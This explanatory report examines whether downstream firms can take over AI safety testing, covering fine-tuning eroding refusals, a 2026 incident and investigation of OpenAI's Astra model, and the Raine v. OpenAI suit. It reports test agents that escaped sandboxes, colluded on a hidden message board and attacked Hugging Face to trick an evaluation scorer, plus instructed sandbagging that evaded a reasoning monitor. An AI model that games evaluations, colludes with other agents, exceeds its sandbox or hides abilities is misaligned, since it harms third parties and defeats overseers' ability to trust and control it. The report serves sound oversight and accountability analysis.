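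*SafeTune* (2026) describes the example closest to a scribe, a small Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on a medical exam barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. It began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. A firm that measured only medical accuracy would have missed the drop in refusals. One repair, which took about three seconds of computing, raised refusals to 72.0%. A stronger version of the same repair cut them to 13.5% and reduced the medical score to 20.7%, so a firm that tries to fix its model has to test the result as well.

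The effect varies widely among other medical models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 61.2 on a measure of unsafe answers, while the original scored 1.6 and another medical version scored 4.8. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical was safer than its base model, while three other medical models were less safe than theirs. Differences in the versions and questions tested may explain the disagreement. Medical fine-tuning does not necessarily affect larger models less. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese medical conversations, it lowered the safety score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 1.55 points and that of an 8-billion-parameter model by 1.10.

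Most of these tests measure whether a model will help with a harmful request, which is a minor worry for a scribe that only doctors use. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tests for errors closer to those a scribe would ordinarily make. It found that a medically fine-tuned version of an 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the original on all six qualities tested, including how well it handled irrelevant information, the order of events and contradictions.

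The most careful of the recent experiments, *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026), found a smaller effect. Paramkusham adapted three small models to healthcare, law and finance and evaluated 216 runs. In the models that had safety training, ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests by 3.3 percentage points on average and by 10.3 points in the worst case. One model at first seemed to have lost most of its safety because the scoring program, which searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe. A firm that writes its own tests could make the same mistake, which supports GovTech's advice to check the judge against human ratings.

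Paramkusham recommends measuring safety again after every adaptation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) goes further and recommends several rounds of fine-tuning and testing, under the various settings a user might choose, though it acknowledges that this takes more computing power. All the fine-tuned models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect may be different in larger models, but a firm can only find out by testing.

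### What downstream companies do in practice

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked people who build software on existing models how they handle safety. They interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 86. They also sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, by the kind or kinds of failure each one involved.

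| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Importance in the survey (of 5) | Share of incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Leaks of private data | 8 | 4.55 | 2.0% |
| Problems in the original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |

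Unreliable behaviour appears in nearly twice as many reports as malicious use. The proposal would leave unreliable behaviour to downstream users and have developers concentrate on preventing malicious use. The practitioners rated irresponsible use as the least important concern, yet it appears in almost a third of the reports. Examples include employers who dismissed staff based on an AI system's decision without human review. The low figures for data problems are less informative, because the database mostly records what users notice, and users rarely see a model's data.

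Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing for safety, but their effort varied a lot. Some read the model's answers to a few random questions, while others combined automatic measures with human review. Only five described studying information about a model's ethics and robustness. Eight relied on model suppliers to follow safe practices. If developers left assessment to firms like these, each side could end up relying on the other. In the survey, the least common practice was collecting users' feedback on safety. About 13% of respondents never did it, which for a scribe would mean ignoring the doctors who correct its drafts.

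When Gao and colleagues asked what made safety work difficult, staff shortages and poor documentation scored highest, at 4.26 out of 5 each. About three-quarters of respondents agreed that they lacked money and time, and 85% that they lacked suitable benchmarks. One interviewee said that no metric could show whether a model was safe enough. GovTech faced the same problem when it declined to set a pass mark.

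These are people's own accounts of their work, and only about one in ten described a product whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage. Makers of medical software may test more thoroughly. The incidents also include products such as self-driving cars, and the interviewees may not have built any of the systems involved. Still, the answers suggest that many downstream companies would need more staff, better tools and more information before they could take over safety assessment.

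### What downstream companies cannot see

More staff would not solve every problem, because only the developer has some of the relevant facts. In the survey, 96% of respondents thought it very or extremely important to check the data used to train the original model, but a firm that builds on a closed model usually can't. This also makes tests that use public questions less reliable, since the model may do well on them because they were in its training data. A firm can avoid this by writing new questions, as GovTech did, but that takes more work.

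Some interviewees worried about backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone plants through the training data and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored scribe could write 300 perfect notes if the trigger never came up. Black-box testing is poorly suited to finding backdoors because it can reveal only the behaviour that the chosen inputs provoke.

Firms can also inherit faults from an intermediary. A software firm may download a version of an open-weight model that a stranger has already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes how such a firm must decide whether to deploy, block or patch the model without a full account of how its supplier made it. The original developer's test results are weak evidence of the altered version's safety, and the person who altered it may not have tested its safety.

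Updates are a problem even for a firm that has tested well. Gao and colleagues report that practitioners struggled to track changes in a model's behaviour over time and to reproduce safety problems they had seen. Once the developer updates a model that it hosts, the 300 clean notes come from a version of the scribe that is no longer in use, and restoring the same assurance would take another 25 hours of checking. A firm that doesn't know about the update has no reason to recheck the scribe. Developers could prevent much of this by announcing updates in advance and keeping the old version available while their customers test the new one.

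## GPT-6 Astra and the test incidents of 2026

Downstream users such as software firms and hospitals can test a model only once they have access to it, but two events at OpenAI in 2026 involved risks that arose before then. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI's tests suggested that another model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI delayed the model's release and limited who could use its strongest functions.

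### How a test led to a real attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find security flaws in software and exploit them. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to contain their actions. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some of the safeguards it gives customers so that the results would reflect the models' actual abilities. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released.

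On 8 July agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

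The problems had begun two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that could not get a file it needed and left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Other agents found the note and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. In late May an internal team noticed the board and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

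In early July the agents' activity disabled the internal service. The managers handling the outage did not understand the message board's significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which cleared the board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new board the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

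### Why the agents attacked

Two non-profits, METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions, including their written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. noze puts the number of messages at more than 70,000.

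The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Most already had an answer they had obtained by cheating, but they had read a public paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject it. The investigators found that this motive appeared more often in the agents' reasoning than the one Fortune (2026) had reported in late July, which was to find answers that would let them pass the test. Some agents did look for answers to particular tasks, and others sought computing resources or passwords for the group to share.

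The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained an answer, so days of further work did not raise their scores. OpenAI's analysis suggests that the tasks themselves were the main reason for the attack, and hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that reason. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now wants to train its models to recognise an impossible task and stop, or ask for help.

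Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. One hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its assigned task, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. A tester who watched only a few agents working alone might have seen just the refusals.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI isolated the internal model's weights and reviewed its research systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

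OpenAI also extended the monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. Before July, this covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. It now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the system's most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Under that rule, the staff who answered the 27 June alert would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

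OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The company also found that the instructions and software it uses with the public ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym.

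### Why customers could not have found the risk

No downstream company had the internal research model, and OpenAI did not plan to give any of them access. The incident did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data, so a hospital using an OpenAI model in its AI scribe would have seen nothing wrong.

Customers did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but their version had safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI later built simulated versions of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets nearby. Without the public version's safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests. A software firm that tested the version it was paying for would have measured Sol's behavior with the safeguards on. It would also have needed to run hundreds of agents at once to see how they influenced one another.

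Usage-level measures would not have helped either, because no customer had requested the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack first and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It could not tell which model was behind them, but OpenAI had records that could identify the model.

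Giving up ExploitGym would have removed the immediate cause of the attack, which a supporter of the proposal could cite in its favour. But the first attempts to get around OpenAI's restrictions came in training, on ordinary work. On 8 May an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet could not open the linked files, and it tried to break into an internal service to get internet access. OpenAI would have had to watch for this behaviour even if it had left every safety test to its customers. Customers who took over the dangerous tests would also need equally secure sandboxes, which few hospitals could build.

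### When an outside firm runs the test

Other companies had such problems too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

OpenAI built the model, chose to lower its safeguards and ran the sandbox, so it was clearly responsible for investigating and repairing the damage. Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer hires an outside firm to run the test. The developer knows how capable the model is and which safeguards it has removed, while the firm controls the network and can stop the run. If the firm leaves a connection open by mistake and the model uses it to attack someone, the developer and the firm have both contributed to the harm.

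The developer and the outside testing firm need to agree before the test who will secure the sandbox, who will watch the agents and who can stop them. OpenAI partly addressed this in August, when it promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. The outside firm would still have to apply the controls, and a small firm may not have the staff. The promise also doesn't settle who compensates a victim. The Record expected the Hugging Face case to raise questions about liability, even though Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

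### How OpenAI assessed Astra

GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was preparing it for release that summer and measured its cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, the policy from which it had removed persuasion in 2025. The framework has two levels for serious cyber capability, and the lower one is High. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model counts as High if it can write working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws nobody has reported yet, or if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

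A model is at the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Both conditions concern how much a person still has to do. An attacker may need his own skill and time with a High model, but little more than an objective with a Critical one.

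On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and test results from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI was sensible to act before it was certain of the result, because a model of this kind could do harm during testing.

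In later tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

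In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. It said that Astra could cause severe harm either through a malicious user or by taking harmful action on its own, and it treated both risks as its responsibility. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more attempts to get prohibited cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. To reduce the risk of the model acting harmfully on its own, OpenAI trained it to stay within its assigned task and added monitoring that can stop an action.

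Astra never went after the nearby targets in the simulated ExploitGym tasks where Sol had done so more than half the time. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of situation. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

### Who received which version

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme received it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and companies that build on OpenAI's models were to follow within days. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says the public version reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to write even a demonstration attack.

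A small group of testers received the full cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed with these testers and then widen access for defensive work.

OpenAI had already set up tiers of this kind for Astra's predecessor in August, when *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access for approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives the share of advanced cybersecurity requests that each version answered in testing.

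| Who has access | Version | Advanced cyber requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Approved defenders, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters around the model | 2% |
| Approved defenders, Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

The first two rows are almost the same because Sol still refused the most advanced requests without the filters around it. The large difference came from a separate model that OpenAI made for this work. A developer that controlled only who could log in, without changing the model, could not have offered these versions.

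### Restricting access depends on testing

Staged access is a way to prevent misuse, but like the safeguards in NIST's guidance, it depends on knowing what the model can do. OpenAI learned from the August tests that Astra needed stronger protection than Sol, and that it should reserve finding flaws and writing attacks for vetted testers. Without that information, OpenAI might have released the full model to everyone, or withheld harmless functions from people who needed them.

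A developer could avoid the first mistake by giving every new model, whatever it can do, only to vetted customers and letting them assess it. OpenAI's arrangement partly works like this, since the company will use its testers' experience to decide when to widen access. An electricity company can also judge better than OpenAI whether a flaw that Astra finds would affect its own network. But somebody has to choose the first testers and tell them what precautions to take, and both decisions depend on how dangerous the model may be. The developer also needs to take precautions earlier, while training the model.

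The restrictions can disrupt ordinary customers' work. OpenAI warned that its safeguards could mistake legitimate work for an attack or unauthorised behaviour, even when it is unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) notes that the task stops for a company that reaches Astra through its own software. If a software firm used Astra to clear a hospital's backlog of unfinished notes overnight, a false alarm could leave the job half done by morning. The firm would have to test for that itself, since OpenAI does not know how the firm's product recovers from an interruption.

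OpenAI also builds products on Astra. On 29 September, it added an appendix to the model's system card covering dots, a line of agents that run continuously. The company had assessed the model less than a month earlier, but continuous operation raised enough new questions to need its own section.

### When Anthropic could not check nationality

Limiting access also requires the developer to know who its users are. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran into this problem on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

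Anthropic cut off every customer because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and general access returned the next day.

The government had not published its reasons, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without it. This is an argument about marginal risk, and Anthropic could make it only because somebody had compared the models. Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's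 safeguards before the launch, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

Anthropic could not comply in a narrower way because it had too many users to check without mistakes. It said hundreds of millions of people had access. Even a nationality check that was right 99.9% of the time would make 100,000 mistakes for every 100 million users, and the order made no allowance for mistakes. Checking a small group is much easier. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reports that a group of US organisations with separate government approval regained access to Mythos 5 before everyone else. OpenAI's plan for Astra's full cyber functions has the same advantage because it begins with a few vetted organisations.

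Checks are harder still when users reach the model through another company. Anthropic may know which software firm pays for an AI scribe, but not which doctors use it or their nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that developers' customers may also need to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A hospital that had to exclude its foreign doctors from using a scribe would lose much of the scribe's benefit.

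The episode is weak evidence about other kinds of misuse prevention. Anthropic had not designed its account checks to establish nationality, and nationality is a poor guide to whether someone intends harm. A developer can catch some abusers from their behaviour without knowing who they are, as OpenAI did with the Russian influence operation. Anthropic relied on this kind of monitoring for Fable and kept customers' data for 30 days to support it. This can also cause problems for downstream users, since a hospital may not want another company to hold its patients' conversations that long.

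### Who should check the developer

OpenAI's assessment of Astra worked largely as the company intended, but its testing in July caused a serious attack, and it had not acted on earlier warnings. That record gives outsiders a reason not to rely on OpenAI's word alone. Its customers would be poor replacements as safety assessors, but an independent investigator with access to the company's records can check what customers cannot see.

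METR and Redwood did some of this, and their account of the motive was more detailed than the early reports. But their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much the agents compromised, or whether its repairs would be adequate. Nearly all their data came from one week in July, so they could not study the warnings of May and June. Greenblatt nevertheless called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates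 air crashes, and a law requiring such access after serious incidents.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder, it prefers that independent researchers lead, or at least review, those investigations.

Independent assessors also need enough time before a release. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra for abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It found that these abilities had grown a great deal since GPT-5.6 Sol. But the institute had too little time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it made no claim about whether the model could evade monitoring in practice.

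OpenAI's tests suggest that a model could hide dangerous abilities from an assessor. The company told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught this less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra did it only on instruction, and OpenAI reports that in ordinary tests the model breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But if a model did hide its abilities, a low score would no longer be good evidence that it was safe to release. This problem doesn't affect Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks, which is based on tests where it succeeded. OpenAI's findings that Astra is below Critical for biological and chemical threats, and below High for AI self-improvement, are more vulnerable. An independent assessor that relied on the same scores could make the same error, so it would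 need access to more than the model's answers and written reasoning.

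## Raine v. OpenAI and the defence that the user broke the rules

Software firms and hospitals can test a model before they rely on it. But OpenAI also offers ChatGPT directly to the public, where the only downstream user is the person typing. One such user, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Part of OpenAI's defence is that Adam broke its terms of use. The case is still under way, and both sides' accounts remain allegations.

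### What the family claims

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC write that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. They allege that it validated those thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family know.

The first is design defect. Under California's rule, as the lawyers state it, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. They say GPT-4o, the model Adam used, fails both tests. Early versions of ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the lawyers allege, OpenAI replaced the refusal with instructions to let users feel heard and to "never change or quit the conversation", while also telling the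 model not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT cut off requests, because it still did so for those that would infringe copyright.

The second claim is failure to warn. A manufacturer has to tell consumers about dangers it knew or could have known about. The lawyers say OpenAI did not adequately warn that users might become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT or that its safeguards had limits. They argue that Adam's parents could have supervised or stopped his use if they had received such a warning.

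The third claim, negligence, concerns how carefully the company behaved. The lawyers say a careful company would have tested GPT-4o comprehensively before selling it, built in hard stops for conversations about suicide and checked users' ages. They allege that Altman cut months of safety testing to launch the model sooner. Jay Edelson, who represents the family, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version to market. This claim conflicts with the proposal to leave safety assessment to downstream users, because under it the developer's duty of care includes testing before release.

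### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

OpenAI then attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The terms that OpenAI relied on forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent, and forbid anyone to use it for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its protective measures (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of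 ChatGPT*).

Edelson called the answer disturbing. He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Lawyers often plead alternative defences, so OpenAI can deny causation and also allege misuse, even though the two may seem inconsistent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes OpenAI questioning the extent to which anyone can attribute a "cause" to the death. If a jury finds a cause, OpenAI can still argue that it was the misuse.

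OpenAI also argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks the claims. This US law generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. A social network can use it as a defence when a user posts something defamatory. It applies less clearly to a chatbot, because OpenAI's own model generated the replies. If the argument succeeded, it would defeat the claims it covered whether or not Adam had broken any rules.

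Outsiders can't readily check either side's account of the conversations. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family's original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, the company added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to publish.

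### Where the case stands

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined *Raine* with 11 other cases over ChatGPT, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) put all 12 cases on hold until a trial judge took over the joint proceeding. The order did not address whether ChatGPT is defective or whether a breach of the terms excuses OpenAI. In May, the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) still described the plaintiffs' claims as allegations.

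The number of cases is growing. OpenAI has said that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they intended to file more. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general brought separate suits against the company in October 2026, and that many of the accusations in those suits resemble ones Meta had recently settled over its social media products.

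### How a contract moves responsibility

OpenAI's misuse defence starts with its acceptable use policy, the list of forbidden uses that a customer agrees to. The argument has four steps:

1. The policy forbids a use, such as asking for advice on self-harm.
2. The user accepts the policy and then does what it forbids.
3. The breach makes the use "misuse".
4. The user, having misused the product, is responsible for the harm.

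The first three steps concern what the user promised, and they give OpenAI a good reason to close an account. The fourth concerns who caused an injury, and a promise alone can't settle that. Suppose a ladder maker's terms forbid standing on the top step, and a ladder collapses under a customer standing there. The customer broke a rule, but a cracked rail may also have contributed to the collapse.

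The developer also writes the rules that the user is accused of breaking. Kevin Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. If a breach were enough to shift responsibility to the user, a developer could reduce its liability by adding a restriction without changing the model. Holding the user responsible makes least sense when the user is vulnerable. A ban on using a chatbot for self-harm applies mostly to people in distress, who are less likely than other customers to consider the terms of a contract.

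Contracts between companies can move the cost more directly. Under Meta's Llama licence, a company that uses or distributes the model must indemnify Meta, or cover its losses, if third parties bring claims over that use. Suppose a small firm builds a companion chatbot on Llama and a family sues both companies. The licence doesn't stop the family from suing Meta, because the family never signed it, but Meta can ask the firm to pay. If the firm has no money or insurance, Meta bears the cost. The clause can give the firm a reason to test its chatbot, but doesn't provide the training data or staff to do so.

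Unlike a software firm, a teenager who wants help with chemistry homework cannot put a price on such a clause, buy insurance or choose another model.

Terms of use also matter little for people who never accepted them. One of the 12 joined cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg misused ChatGPT, but his mother had made no promise to OpenAI that she could have broken. Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let that suit continue alongside the one over his mother, partly because encouraging harm to others and encouraging self-harm are different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

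Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI told the court it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument doesn't depend on a contract, so it could work against a claim by a victim who never used ChatGPT.

### When a forbidden use is still foreseeable

The Raines rely on a rule that a design must be reasonably safe for foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. A forbidden use can still be foreseeable; carmakers, for example, have to allow for the "ordinary abuse" of a car even where a contract prohibits it.

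A ban on a use is some evidence that the developer expected it, since companies rarely forbid things nobody would think of doing. But lawyers also add bans as a precaution, so a long list of prohibitions doesn't show that the company expected users to break each one often, or foresaw how serious the consequences might be.

OpenAI's instructions to its model are better evidence. If the family's account of them is right, OpenAI had told ChatGPT how to respond when a user talks about suicide, so it is hard to call that use unforeseeable. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's moderation system detected the use, flagging 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing in the product then ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

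Use by teenagers was foreseeable too. In a memorandum filed with their request to join the related cases, lawyers in those cases cite a Pew Research finding that the share of teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork had doubled since 2023. OpenAI could reply that it expected teenagers to have their parents' consent, which its terms require. The family's lawyers say OpenAI did not verify age or consent, and without a check the rule depended on teenagers choosing to follow it.

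Even when a developer could have foreseen the misuse, a jury may find that the design was reasonable, or that both sides were partly at fault. California lets juries divide fault by percentage, which may be why OpenAI's answer includes the words "in part". In a hypothetical case with $10 million in damages, the company would pay $7 million if the jury put 30% of the fault on the user. Misuse can therefore reduce what a developer owes, but the developer still has a duty to design for the misuse it expects.

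Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes two cases in which courts asked whether the disputed features worked like the parts and safety devices that product law already covers, and so avoided asking whether software as a whole is a product. The guide adds that even a company that wins may first have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments. This could tempt a developer to test less so that it has fewer embarrassing documents, but a negligence claim like the Raines' discourages that because the lack of testing is part of the accusation.

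### Can a user assess a chatbot?

A user can judge, for example, whether a chatbot's answers are clear or whether it gets a known fact wrong, but it is much harder to judge whether it will respond safely in a crisis. Adam could not have learned from his early conversations about geometry and Spanish grammar how ChatGPT would respond months later to someone who was suicidal.

Rare faults are also hard for one person to find. Suppose a chatbot responds dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000. Someone who has 3,000 conversations with it has only about a 3% chance of seeing the fault, and may be harmed the first time they see it. The lawyers' memorandum cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If each had one conversation a week, the fault would occur about 7,000 times a week. The developer could find it by testing or by studying conversations, though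 studying them reduces users' privacy.

The family's lawyers say OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. A user who asked a few worrying questions in a new chat would be testing the safeguards when they work best, and sensible replies could lead them to conclude wrongly that the product is safe. A developer can simulate hundreds of long conversations with distressed users before release without putting anyone in danger.

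The condition that puts a user at risk may also impair his judgement. A doctor checking a scribe's draft can compare it with the consultation he remembers. A distressed teenager has nothing similar against which to check a chatbot's replies, and if the family is right that ChatGPT fostered dependence, the product was also weakening their son's ability to assess it.

Parents are better placed in some ways, but they usually can't see the conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls after the family sued. The family's lawyers object that parents have to find the controls and turn them on, which leaves families with a job the company should do. Optional controls help parents who already suspect a problem more than those who think their child is doing homework.

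### Causation and users who evade safeguards

OpenAI's best reply is that a product can respond badly without causing a death. Suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI says Adam's difficulties began long before he used ChatGPT. The family has pleaded that the design was a "substantial factor", so it doesn't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. It still has to show that ChatGPT made a real difference. Showing that Adam talked to it about suicide is not enough, because many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide would be at risk without one.

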